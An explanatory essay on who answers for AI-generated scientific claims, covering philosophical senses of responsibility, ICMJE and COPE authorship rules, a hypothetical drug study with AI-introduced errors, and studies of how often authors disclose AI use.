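# Human accountability and responsibility for AI-generated scientific claims

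## What it means to answer for a scientific claim

Someone is accountable for a scientific claim if others can call on them to explain it, correct it, and bear consequences if it is wrong. Researchers take on this duty when they put their names to a published finding. Anyone who doubts the finding can ask them how they reached it and can expect them to correct any errors. If they cheated, an employer or funder can punish them.

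The arrangement assumes that the people named on a paper did the work, or at least that one of them vouched for each part. That assumption has weakened because large language models, programs trained on huge quantities of text to continue or answer whatever a user types, now write code, analyse data and draft papers. Scientists have mostly kept the responsibility with human authors. Binz, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?*, describe a general consensus that a language model cannot be a co-author, because nobody can hold it accountable for the accuracy of the work. The person who answers for a paper may therefore have done little of the work it reports.

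### What AI systems do in research

Four groups of scientists with opposed views wrote the article by Binz and colleagues. One group, Eric Schulz and his co-contributors, reported that their labs used language models to revise drafts, help with programming, word questionnaires and summarise papers. In September 2023, GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote the first draft of the group's contribution from meeting notes. The group saw no need for new rules, since authors already have to check what they publish, whatever its source. Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West objected in the same article that a language model produces text without communicative intent or accountability for accuracy. Despite their difference in tone, the two positions are compatible on who answers for a claim, because if the model is not accountable for the text, whoever publishes it has to be.

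By 2026, an AI research agent, a system built on a language model, can carry out several research steps, such as searching, coding, analysing and writing, with little human input between them. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, find the same few components across such systems: a literature search tool, the ability to run code, several agents in different roles (usually one acts as critic), rounds of revision based on the critic's comments, and a shared memory. A minority also operate laboratory equipment. Some systems produce a whole scientific report in a single run. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had written.

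In a position paper, Bisht and colleagues argue against fully autonomous discovery. That argument may date quickly, but some of their observations matter here even if it does. In the examples they looked at, people still chose the problem, supplied the data and defined success. The time and effort needed to find out that a result is wrong also differ greatly between fields. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, can do so in seconds, while an attempt to synthesise a new material can take months and yield a result that itself needs interpreting. Clinical results are among the slower ones to check. The paper also cites a count covering 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others. The count does not show that AI caused the difference, since productive people may adopt tools sooner, but it suggests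 that the heaviest users have the most papers to answer for.

### A drug study with two errors

In a hypothetical case, four authors publish a study of a drug. An AI research agent ran the statistical analysis and drafted the text. One author submitted the paper to a journal, and the other three skimmed it. Some months later, a reader discovers that one of the cited papers does not exist. Then someone reruns the analysis and finds that one regression (an estimate of how an outcome varies with other measured quantities) used the data column with patients' readings from before treatment instead of after. None of the four intended either error, and nobody yet knows whether the main conclusion holds.

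Who is responsible? The word covers at least four different things, and the answer changes with each.

### Four senses of responsibility

In the weakest sense, being responsible for something means having caused it. The agent is responsible in this sense because it picked the column and produced the reference. A faulty freezer can be responsible for ruined samples in the same sense, but no one expects it to explain what happened. An error can also have several causes. Whoever gave two columns in the file similar names contributed to this one, and so, arguably, did three authors who might have noticed it.

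Answerability is the ability to give the reasons for a claim when asked. The legal philosopher Gardner, in *The Mark of Responsibility*, treats this ability as the basic form of responsibility. He adds that a person must have had reasons when acting and must be able to give those same reasons later, at the trial or the inquiry, without making any up. This condition matters a good deal when a machine has done the work. Suppose the journal asks the submitting author about the regression. The author could ask the agent to justify its choice of column and forward its fluent reply. But the agent would have composed that reason after the event, and the reason may have played no part in the analysis, so the author would not have answered by Gardner's test. An honest reply would explain what the author checked before submitting and why that seemed enough.

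Being open to sanction is a separate matter. A journal can refuse an author's future papers, a university can dismiss her, and colleagues can stop believing her. Gardner groups punishment, apology and compensation under "consequential responsibility", which means having to bear the unwelcome results of a wrong. He notes that the wrong may be someone else's.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to pay a penalty for it. For scientific claims, it is worth treating compensation separately because it follows different rules. Suppose a hospital changed its doses because of the drug study and a patient was harmed. A party that made no scientific error, such as an employer, could have to pay. It is also possible that the four authors would be disgraced without owing any money.

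### Shoemaker's distinction

Moral philosophers have a well-known division of their own. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that a full theory of moral responsibility has to include three distinct conceptions of it. Talbert (2016), in *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of Shoemaker's later book of that name, sets out the developed version:

- Attributability concerns character. An action is attributable to someone when it shows what that person cares about or is committed to, and the fitting responses are admiration and disdain.
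- Answerability concerns judgement. One can ask an answerable person why she did the thing, and also why she did it instead of the alternative.
- Accountability concerns regard for other people, and the fitting responses are gratitude and anger.

Shoemaker keeps them apart because a person can meet the conditions of one and fail those of another. He argues that psychopaths are open to disdain for cruelty but not to criticism for poor judgement, because they can barely see other people's interests as reasons.

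Shoemaker's answerability corresponds to the ability to give reasons. He also requires those reasons to be contrastive, so the journal's editors want to know why the regression used this column and not the other one. His accountability corresponds to being open to sanction. In the 2011 paper, to hold someone to account is to sanction them, by showing resentment, by public shaming or by something harsher. Attributability has no exact counterpart. Causation is the closest, but the agent caused the wrong regression without revealing anything about anybody's character, while skimming a drug paper before putting one's name to it may reveal a lot. Compensation falls outside the scheme, which deals with moral responsibility and not with who owes money.

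Smith (2012) rejects this division in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, and argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She uses two of Shoemaker's own examples. In one, George gives his wife Martha carnations every anniversary, never noticing her hints that she wants something else, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, he has several affairs and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks the examples involve two kinds of responsibility, but Smith thinks George is responsible in the same way for both failings, and that one is much more serious. She points out that if Martha lost her temper over the carnations, nothing about George would have changed, so her reaction cannot settle what kind of responsibility he bears.

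That seems a strong reply about morality. It does less to undermine the separation in science, where institutions impose sanctions under their own rules, and Smith herself allows that legal punishment may carry extra conditions. Her account also helps with the three authors who skimmed. Smith holds that people are answerable for whatever reflects their judgement of what matters, including many unintentional omissions. Failing to read closely seems to be such an omission. Even if the three can't say anything about the regression, it still makes sense to demand that they justify having signed.

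So a person can be open to a demand for reasons about AI-generated work without being able to meet it. From here on, "answerability" means the ability to meet that demand. "Accountability" has its usual meaning in research ethics, which is broader than Shoemaker's and includes answerability. Resnik and Hosseini (2024), in *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*, expect an author to be able to answer questions about the work intelligibly after publication and to face legal, financial or social consequences if found at fault.

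### Why science attaches claims to named people

This matters largely because readers cannot check everything for themselves. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, observed that scientists do not repeat one another's experiments unless a result is important and something about it looks wrong. His example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team isolated 47 events from more than two million photographs. Collecting the data took perhaps 50 person-years, and many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the article was produced.

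In Hardwig's formula, the reader, B, has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe a claim *p*. B's evidence bears on whether A did the necessary inquiry and knows the subject, and it adds nothing to the case for *p* itself. A chain of such beliefs can be long, but it has to end with somebody who holds the evidence for *p*. Because outsiders cannot weigh the arguments, whether A has a stake in the result, is lying, or refuses to admit mistakes matters more to them than to A's peers. Readers of an anonymous claim have no such information about the person who made it.

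Now run the drug study through the formula. A doctor who reads it believes that the authors have good grounds for the regression. The submitting author believes in the regression because the agent's draft reported it. The other three believe in it because a colleague was content to submit it. Nobody in the line ever looked at the column. Many of the 99 physicists could not have explained a given number either, but there the chain did end with people who had made the measurements. (Some philosophers would speak of a responsibility gap in the drug case, an error for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility.)

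Hardwig's argument has led many philosophers to say that science depends on trust. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, thinks that reliance, which is weaker, is enough. Trusting a colleague's report means assuming that she has good reasons for it, while relying on it means assuming only that she is able to report on good grounds and is trying to. A baseball manager relies in this way on hitters who miss more often than they hit. Reliance does not require goodwill, because self-interest is enough of a motive. This is one way to understand what reputation contributes. A scientist who would lose her standing by publishing rubbish has a reason to try, and readers know this even when they know little else about her.

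But Machery holds that reliance is justified only if the signs one goes by indicate competence and effort. A good publication record is a fair sign of both for work that the author did, but a much weaker one for an analysis that an agent ran, unless the author also has a record of checking such analyses carefully.

People easily stop checking even each other's work. Machery describes a senior scientist whose postdoctoral researcher had made up his data. She had stopped reviewing the originals after his first exciting results. Ratti (2018) argues in *Epistemic Trust* that senior co-authors in that position are responsible precisely because they trusted blindly, even if nobody charges them with misconduct. The agent in the drug study was not a dishonest colleague, but the authors who skimmed made much the same mistake, so Ratti's verdict seems to apply to them too. Hardwig is surely right that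 nobody can verify everything, so a sensible limit would be to hold authors responsible only for checks within their reach. An author who knew no statistics might not have been able to rebuild the whole analysis, but could have looked up a reference in a minute.

A name on a paper also gives readers someone to write to. Correcting a published error usually takes a person who has the data and code and feels obliged to reopen them. Resnik and Hosseini ask scientists to take responsibility for the errors their AI systems make, explain why those errors occurred, and be open about the limits of what they know. The last request is reasonable because even experts cannot interpret the enormous number of calculations inside a large neural network. An author may be able to establish that the agent used the wrong column but never learn why.

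### The chain of accountability

In practice, accountability is a sequence of steps carried out by different bodies. A journal requires named authors so that there is someone to ask. The authors disclose what they used AI for and sometimes how they checked its output. The authors check the work first, then reviewers and readers do. When an error gets through, the authors and the journal correct the record, if necessary by retraction, a formal notice that nobody should rely on the paper any longer. An institution may punish people for serious misconduct. If the error did harm, a court may order somebody to pay compensation.

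A failure early in the sequence causes problems later. If the four authors never disclosed the agent, the reviewers had no special reason to look up the references, and an investigator who comes across the nonexistent paper will first suspect a person of inventing it. If nobody kept the code, the journal's editors cannot tell whether the mistake in the regression was the only one or one of many. Misconduct rules generally excuse honest error and apply to people who acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so any punishment will depend heavily on what the submitting author knew about how the agent tended to behave and what she checked before sending the paper in. The injured patient must show that the study caused the harm and find a party that is legally liable for it, which may be someone other than the four authors.

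## Why only people can be named as authors

A journal needs someone who can answer questions about a paper, so it matters whom the journal accepts as an author. In medicine and many neighbouring fields, the usual definition comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). Its *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four criteria, all of which an author must meet. An AI research agent like the one in the drug study arguably meets two.

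### The four criteria

ICMJE requires an author to have contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to the acquisition, analysis or interpretation of the data. The agent ran the statistical analysis, so on a plain reading it meets this requirement. A human statistician would get credit for running the same regression, and the criteria include no test of her thought process. This weakens the objection that ICMJE wants an intellectual contribution and that a machine's work is not intellectual.

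An author must also have drafted the work or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content. The agent wrote the draft, and three of the four human authors only skimmed it, so they have a weaker claim than the agent to meeting this requirement.

The agent has difficulty meeting the requirement to give final approval of the version to be published. It could print a sentence approving the draft. But if it printed a refusal, the submitting author could reword her request and run it again, or ignore the refusal, and nobody would accuse her of overriding a colleague. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) treat approval as a form of consent, which is valid only if it comes from someone able to make an informed choice based on their own values and preferences. ICMJE tells researchers not to keep colleagues off the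 byline by denying them the chance to review or approve a manuscript, but this protection does not help the agent, because giving it that chance would change nothing.

Finally, an author must agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. ICMJE bans AI authors on this ground, reasoning that a chatbot cannot be responsible for accuracy, integrity and originality. The duty is narrower than "all aspects" suggests. An author agrees to make sure that somebody properly investigates and resolves questions about any part of the paper. She need not know every answer, but she should be able to say which co-author is responsible for which part. If a reader queries the regression in the drug study, three of the authors can refer the question to the one who submitted it. That author cannot pass it on, because ICMJE makes humans responsible for any material that AI helped to produce.

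So an agent could analyse the data and write the paper better than any person and still not qualify as an author. The criteria are also applied less strictly than they are written. ICMJE lets the authors decide which of them qualify, and it sends disputes to their institution, not to the editor. Unless one of the four authors complained, the journal would probably never learn that three of them had skimmed the paper.

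### Section V and the COPE statement

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several journal papers listed it as a co-author. Most publishers responded by prohibiting the practice.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, took its position on 13 February 2023. Like ICMJE, COPE (2023) reasoned that an AI tool cannot take responsibility for the work. It added that a tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare whether it has a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. The authors are responsible for the whole manuscript, including the parts that a tool produced. The position has also been adopted outside medicine, by the American Mathematical Society's publications committee in AMS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*. COPE has also advised journals to retract papers when they cannot verify the authorship or have serious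 concerns about accountability, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

In January 2026, ICMJE added a Section V on AI to its recommendations, with separate parts for authors, reviewers and editors. Much of *Use of AI by Authors* repeats the authorship rules; ICMJE (2026) explains in an annotated copy that some guidance appears more than once because some readers consult only the parts they need. The new rules are that authors may not cite AI-generated material as a primary source, and that a journal may in some circumstances treat a failure to disclose AI use as misconduct. In *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, ICMJE tells editors to ask authors about AI use and warns that authors might not admit to it. It considers help with spelling and grammar generally acceptable, but says the acceptability of generated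 content depends on the context.

The same revision also covers access to data, which may matter just as much for accountability, though that passage is not about AI. All authors should be able to review the data behind the results, and editors may ask which authors had access and took part in the analysis. If an editor had asked this about the drug study, its authors would have had to answer that none of them took part in the analysis.

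### The argument from moral agency

ICMJE and COPE state their reasons in a sentence or two. Resnik and colleagues offer a much fuller defence of the rule. Set out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. An author must consent to publication, answer questions about the work and bear sanctions if something is wrong with it.
2. Only a moral agent, a being that can act on moral choices, can do these things.
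3. Current AI systems are not moral agents.
4. Therefore current AI systems cannot be authors.

Some philosophers dispute that every author must be responsible. Neil Levy thinks this requirement is too strong for large collaborations. Luciano Floridi, as Resnik and colleagues present him, would let journals name AI systems as authors while humans remained answerable. Resnik and colleagues reply that someone has to be responsible when data are irreproducible or an image looks fabricated. That is surely right, but it shows only that a paper needs at least one responsible author, and Floridi's scheme would provide one.

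Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues (2023), in *Editors' statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies*, come closer to filling this gap. They edit bioethics and humanities journals and concede that the rule may seem to settle the matter "by sheer stipulation". They justify it by saying that their journals exist partly to foster a community of people who think responsibly about ethical questions, and not merely to generate publishable papers. This is a good reason for a bioethics journal but a weaker one for a journal that reports crystal structures. A plainer reason for both is that readers take the byline as a list of people who will answer for the paper, so an AI system's name on it would mislead them.

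Authors' tasks differ in whether they require a moral agent. Answering questions seems to be the least demanding. Both groups of writers accept that a language model can give some account of how it produced its output. Such an account fails Gardner's test if the model composed it afterwards, but the fault is inaccuracy, which developers might one day fix without creating a moral agent.

Only an entity with something to lose can bear a sanction. *Authorship Without Writing* (Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) observes that language models have no interests, so they cannot benefit from credit or be harmed by blame. But an entity can have something to lose without being a moral agent. A company can sign a contract and pay a fine whether or not it can feel guilt.

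This comparison also shows a weakness in COPE's legal reason, which would no longer hold if legislators or courts made AI systems legal persons. Resnik and colleagues argue that legal status would not settle an ethical question. They also doubt that the law will change quickly. Corporations have had legal rights in the United States for more than 130 years, but patent law still does not recognise them as inventors.

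The claim that AI systems are not moral agents is the most contested. Resnik and colleagues argue that acting on a moral choice involves understanding one's duty and having an internal motivation to do it. They find insufficient evidence that current agents have what this requires, including a body, consciousness, self-awareness, a personal history and emotions such as shame. They acknowledge that other philosophers use a less demanding standard, by which some present systems have a degree of moral agency. They also leave open the possibility that future systems will meet their own standard, but see no reason to act on that now, just as nobody lets an eight-year-old vote on the grounds that she will be an adult in ten years.

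The rule probably does not need this step, which would make it depend on an unsolved problem about consciousness. A journal that discovers a fabricated result can damage a scientist's career, but it cannot penalize an agent in any comparable way. An agent's consent is also worth very little when the user can rerun the request. Both points apply to current systems under either the high bar or the low one.

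### Senior authors who write nothing

A harder question is whether someone who has a language model write an entire paper can count as its author. Hurshman and colleagues answer it with two cases. Professor Smith gives her postdoc, Charlie, the idea for a thesis, a rough structure and some representative citations. He writes a draft, she criticises it, and he revises it. She checks the argument and the citations, then signs as senior author. Professor Jones does exactly the same with a language model she also calls Charlie. She discloses its role and submits the paper as sole author.

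Smith meets the ICMJE criteria without writing a word. She contributed to the conception, reviewed the draft critically, approved the final version and accepted accountability. Jones made the same contribution, so if Smith is an author, Jones must be one too. Hurshman and colleagues conclude that journals should either accept Jones's authorship or revise the criteria. A revision would probably take authorship away from many human researchers.

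Hurshman and colleagues reject the requirement that every author write some of the text, which would rule out Smith, as too strict for research. They cite a 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccine modelling with more than 15,000 co-authors, most of whom could not have written any of it. They allow that poetry and law may need a different concept of authorship. One could also distinguish the two cases by pointing out that Smith mentors a young researcher and Jones does not. Hurshman and colleagues agree that the loss of mentoring is serious and may be a good reason to discourage the practice, but they argue that it has no bearing on how much Jones contributed to the paper.

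The two cases differ most in accountability. Charlie the postdoc can explain what he did, and he shares the blame if he invented a source. Jones has no such colleague. Hurshman and colleagues accept that she must therefore check more than Smith does, and may have to vouch for every part of the paper. If she does, they suggest, her contribution may be more authorial than Smith's. This seems right for a bioethics article, where a careful reader can test the argument on the page. It is much less reassuring for the drug study, where the submitting author could have read every sentence several times without discovering that the regression used the wrong column.

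The analogy also depends on Jones having supplied the idea. If an agent chooses the question, does the analysis and writes the paper, its user may not meet the contribution criterion, and the agent cannot meet the accountability criterion. Resnik and colleagues call this the "no eligible authors" problem. They would prevent it by requiring people to contribute substantially from the start. If nobody did, a person might still qualify by auditing the data, proposing another interpretation or reproducing an experiment. An audit would be worth having anyway, but requiring extra work so that a finished paper can have an author is a little odd.

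Revising the authorship criteria is not a new idea. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* already describes them as not always practical, because research in different disciplines needs different contributions.

### Should editors ask who wrote the paper?

Udo Schuklenk, who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, thinks that the authorless paper is a pseudo-problem. In his July 2026 commentary, *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, he argues that a journal's job is to certify that a manuscript makes a competent and original contribution. Double-anonymised review hides the authors' names because they have no bearing on merit. Editors also cannot find out who wrote the sentences. Detection software is unreliable and tends to flag the prose of non-native English speakers, and nobody can verify what authors report about themselves.

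In his view, a journal needs a guarantor, an identifiable person who guarantees that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who accepts professional consequences if they are not. Anyone who has reviewed, fact-checked and approved an AI-drafted manuscript can give that guarantee. A person then becomes accountable by submitting the paper rather than by writing it. Funders and promotion committees can work out who deserves credit.

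Schuklenk agrees with ICMJE that a human must answer for the paper, but he does not require that person to have helped produce it. This resolves the cases of Jones and of the user whose agent did everything. But an editor who cannot verify that a guarantor wrote the text cannot verify that she checked the sources either. Schuklenk mentions authors who send his journal two or three article-length manuscripts a week on a wide range of topics, and they could sign warrants at the same rate. He would presumably answer that sanctions follow when someone finds a false claim, but that works only if readers find enough false claims.

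A paper's origin can also bear on its merit. A reviewer can judge a bioethics essay by its argument alone, but in an empirical study, how the authors produced the analysis is part of the evidence for the result. This is why ICMJE wants authors to describe AI used for analysis in the methods section.

### What users of research agents owe

Resnik and colleagues argue that scientists who deploy research agents have a duty to oversee them, disclose what the agents contributed, and be accountable for the research after publication. Oversight means staying engaged throughout and treating the agent like a graduate student or postdoc who will make mistakes and need criticism. Resnik and colleagues maintain that scientists should not sacrifice rigour and accountability for efficiency, though some researchers will object that such oversight defeats the purpose of a system designed to work alone. They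 can, however, imagine routine work such as carbon dating becoming highly automated.

Accountability after publication can include answering questions, correcting errors, helping other scientists reproduce the results, replying to journalists, and sharing data and code. Resnik and colleagues also suggest that each agent carry a tracking number, so that researchers could link a recurring error to the system behind it. The number would work like the serial number on an electron microscope and would not make the agent an author.

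They hold that if an agent invents data or plagiarises, the scientist who used it is morally responsible. They admit that this is harsher than the usual treatment of a principal investigator whose student cheats, but they think it would be indefensible to hold nobody responsible. The need to hold someone responsible does not by itself show that it should be the user. Their example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop provides a stronger argument. The parent is responsible because he had a duty to supervise the child and failed. By that reasoning, a scientist who never looked at the output is clearly at fault, while one who checked carefully and missed a well-hidden fabrication is much less so.

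### What editors agree on

*Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a panel of five current and former editors of statistical and medical journals, who discussed these questions in August 2026 at the Joint Statistical Meetings, a large statistics conference. The panel agreed that an AI system cannot be an author, that the human authors remain accountable, and that authors should disclose substantial AI assistance. When judging whether a use of AI was acceptable, the editors cared less about how much text a machine had written than about whether the authors understood the work, had checked it and could defend it. Paul Albert of *Statistics in Medicine* described postdocs who brought back plausible AI output and could not explain it when questioned.

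The editors disagreed about how much of the thinking an author may hand over to AI. Lan Wang, formerly of the *Annals of Statistics*, welcomed help with language and finding earlier work but had reservations about using AI to generate ideas or whole papers. Jun Yan of the *Journal of Data Science* would allow help with ideas, code and proofs, because in his experience a person still led the process. His co-editor preferred to limit the use of AI to generate ideas. The editors also disagreed about how much detail a disclosure needs.

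Wang worried that a generated proof can be confidently worded yet contain an error that authors and reviewers miss. When someone in the audience proposed translating proofs into Lean, a proof assistant's language, Albert asked whether an AI checker might repeat the generator's mistake. This concern is serious if the checker is another language model, but it applies less to Lean, which accepts only steps its rules allow. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem.

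Another audience member asked who should get the credit if a powerful system produced correct and creative research. Wang and Minge Xie, a former editor of *The American Statistician*, accepted that AI might eventually supply a major share of a paper, but the panel had no answer for how to credit it. A suggestion that authors defend their papers in public discussion met with some enthusiasm, since this would at least show whether they understood their own work. Mark Glickman, who chaired the session, cautioned that it could disadvantage less confident speakers.

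## Disclosure of AI use and how often authors comply

Most journals now require authors who have made substantial use of AI to disclose it. Resnik and colleagues compare disclosing research agents to disclosing other tools. Listing the agent lets other scientists judge how far to trust the parts of a paper that relied on it. But in most fields, very few authors disclose their use of AI.

### What authors have to disclose

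Journals that follow ICMJE usually ask authors to disclose AI use twice, in the cover letter and in the paper. The Canadian medical journal BCMJ, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Assisted Technology*, asks for the second disclosure in the acknowledgments. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that the methods section was the most common place for disclosure across thousands of journals. The Usher Institute's *Disclosure & Transparency*, a university guide to publishers' rules, tells authors to name the tool and its version and to explain how and why they used it. Some journals also ask for the prompts and outputs.

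Journals usually exempt light language help from disclosure rules. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that many journals require disclosure when authors use AI to create, review, revise or edit text, but not when they use it to check grammar and spelling. He finds the distinction unclear. A language model asked to correct a paragraph's grammar will often reword it as well, so the author must decide whether that was checking or editing.

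*Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2025) proposes a more principled test that sorts AI use into cases where disclosure is mandatory, optional or unnecessary. Disclosure is mandatory when the use is both intentional and substantial. Substantial use includes letting AI make decisions that directly affect the results, or having it generate or analyse content, data or images. The drug study would clearly need a disclosure, because the agent chose the data column and ran the regression. Researchers would not need to disclose that a word processor automatically corrected a typing error.

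Proposals differ on which uses of AI authors should have to disclose. Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, reverse their earlier view and argue that mandatory disclosure of writing help is unnecessary and counterproductive. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (2026), a post on a publishing industry blog, would exempt even the drafting of text, arguing that it does not affect data or methods. That argument is more convincing for a laboratory report than for a review article, where drafting includes deciding what the evidence shows. By contrast, Science Editor's *Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct* argues that authors should declare every use, in enough detail for readers to distinguish the author's ideas from the AI's changes.

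In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure was for 21 research tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Generating synthetic data scored 4.02, proposing hypotheses 3.54 and writing or editing code 2.96, while editing for readability came near the bottom. Ratings rose by about half a point if the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by nearly as much if the author did most of it and checked the output closely. Respondents seem to have wanted to know in large part whether a person had been paying attention. However, their answers varied widely, and people with opinions about disclosure were probably more likely to respond.

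A common disclosure rule may be coming. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) announced three rounds of consultation on a "Vancouver Standard", with support from COPE, the International Science Council and a publishers' association. The organisers plan to refine a draft in late 2026 and early 2027. The International Science Council's *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026), the paper for the second round, still leaves open which uses authors should disclose, where they should disclose them, and how they should signal responsibility.

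### How many authors disclose

He and Bu checked 5,114 journals for AI policies in January 2025 and found that about 70% had one. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI and two allowed it without disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. He and Bu also searched 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 that disclosed AI help with writing in their methods or acknowledgements. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025. Two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with a policy, roughly the same as the proportion of journals that have one, so the policies do not seem to have prompted many disclosures. However, He and Bu did not know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have been too new to affect the papers.

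Other studies of published articles cover narrower fields. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) sampled full texts from engineering journals, including subscription articles, and read all those that an automated search flagged as containing a disclosure. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (Ans, Maggio and colleagues, 2026) examined empirical articles in 24 journals. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) searched the acknowledgements in *JAMA Network Open*, a general medical journal.

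Two studies counted authors' disclosures of AI use in submissions to medical journals. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, covers 49 journals of BMJ Group, which has required authors to disclose and describe AI use since April 2024. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, by Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, covers 13 journals of the JAMA Network, which began asking about AI use in 2023. Mohapatra and Pruthi collected disclosure statements from two computer science conferences. ICLR, a machine learning conference, encouraged authors to disclose AI use in a separate section of the manuscript. EMNLP, a language processing conference, let them disclose it in the paper or in a submission checklist.

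| Study | Papers | Number examined | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Published since 2023, many fields | 75,172 | 0.1% (76) |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | *JAMA Network Open* articles, January 2022 to March 2025 | 7,251 | 0.2% (15) |
| Ans and colleagues | Medical education articles, January to July 2025 | 2,046 | 2.5% (51) |
| Cokyasar | Engineering articles, March 2023 to December 2025 | 7,470 | 1.7% (3.7% in 2025 alone) |
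| Perlis and colleagues | JAMA Network submissions, September 2023 to May 2025 | 82,829 | 2.7% (2,257) |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | BMJ Group submissions, April to November 2024 | 25,114 | 5.7% (1,431) |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 | 3,216 | 40% (1,290) |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | Papers submitted to ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 64% (12,577) |

Disclosure rates are rising where researchers have tracked them. In the JAMA Network, they rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. Cokyasar found no disclosures before 2023, then rates of 1.1% in 2024 and 3.7% in 2025.

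### Why the rates differ so much

Perlis and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions to *JAMA Network Open*, while Wolfrath and colleagues found a disclosure in only 0.2% of its published articles. The two studies counted different uses of AI. The submission form covers any use in creating or editing the manuscript, and nearly 12% of declarations across the JAMA Network concerned data analysis and statistics. Wolfrath and colleagues counted only help with writing. Their study period also began in January 2022, before ChatGPT was released and well before the journal asked authors about AI use, and many submissions are never published. These differences probably do not explain all of the twentyfold gap.

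An author who has used AI and answers "no" on a submission form has made a false statement to the journal, whereas one who leaves a sentence out of the acknowledgements may have forgotten. A question at submission therefore probably leads to more disclosures, although readers may never see them. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* proposes giving editors a full account in every case and readers a statement in proportion to the risk that AI influenced the science. Readers would then be told if an AI agent ran a regression, but not if AI only corrected commas.

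Whether the publisher provides a place for the statement also matters. Elsevier asks authors for a separate declaration on generative AI, and 7.0% of its engineering articles in Cokyasar's 2025 sample carried one, compared with 1.4% at both Wiley and IEEE and none at the American Chemical Society. Without Elsevier, the overall rate for 2025 would have been 1.3%. Cokyasar thinks this probably explains the contrast with He and Bu, who used mostly open-access copies and so missed many of Elsevier's articles. The dedicated section and the checklist probably help explain the high conference rates too, but computer scientists may also be more comfortable admitting to AI use.

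Some high disclosure rates come from a loose definition of disclosure. *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency* (Zhan and Moore, 2026) analysed 10,000 preprints from the biology server bioRxiv and reported that the share disclosing any AI use rose from 54% in 2024 to 58% in 2025. Its finer classification found no detectable disclosure in 69.8% of the same preprints, which is hard to reconcile with those rates. About a quarter named a tool without a clear purpose, and some of these may be studies of the tool rather than papers written with it. Only 2.2% named both a tool and a purpose, which is much closer to the rates in the journal studies. In Cokyasar's sample, too, more than twice as many articles mentioned a language model as stated that the authors had used one for writing.

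### What detectors can and cannot add

These percentages are not compliance rates, because nobody knows how many authors had AI use to disclose. AlFayyad and colleagues cite surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI in their research, but they may not have used it for every paper. Several studies therefore run manuscripts through a detector, a program that estimates the likelihood that a language model produced a text.

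Suppose that 100 of 1,000 manuscripts use AI, and a detector flags 90 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 900, 9 of its 99 flags (about 9%) are wrong. If it wrongly flags 10%, 90 of its 180 flags (half) are wrong. False flags can also make the estimated disclosure rate too low. If 20 of the 100 manuscripts that used AI disclosed it, the true rate is 20%. Dividing disclosures by flags gives about 20% when the detector wrongly flags 1%, but only 11% when it wrongly flags 10%.

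In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale measured false alarms directly, using manuscripts from before ChatGPT that ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) had kept. The detector flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts from that period (0.22%), compared with 23% in 2024. Unless the detector is much less accurate on recent human prose, false alarms can explain only a small fraction of the 2024 figure.

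The AACR requires authors to disclose AI use, but fewer than 25% did, according to a *Nature* report quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). In the first half of 2025, an AI-text detector flagged the abstracts of 36% of 7,177 manuscripts, while authors disclosed AI use in only 9% of all submissions. These figures would mean that exactly a quarter of users complied only if every disclosing paper was also flagged and the detector missed no AI use.

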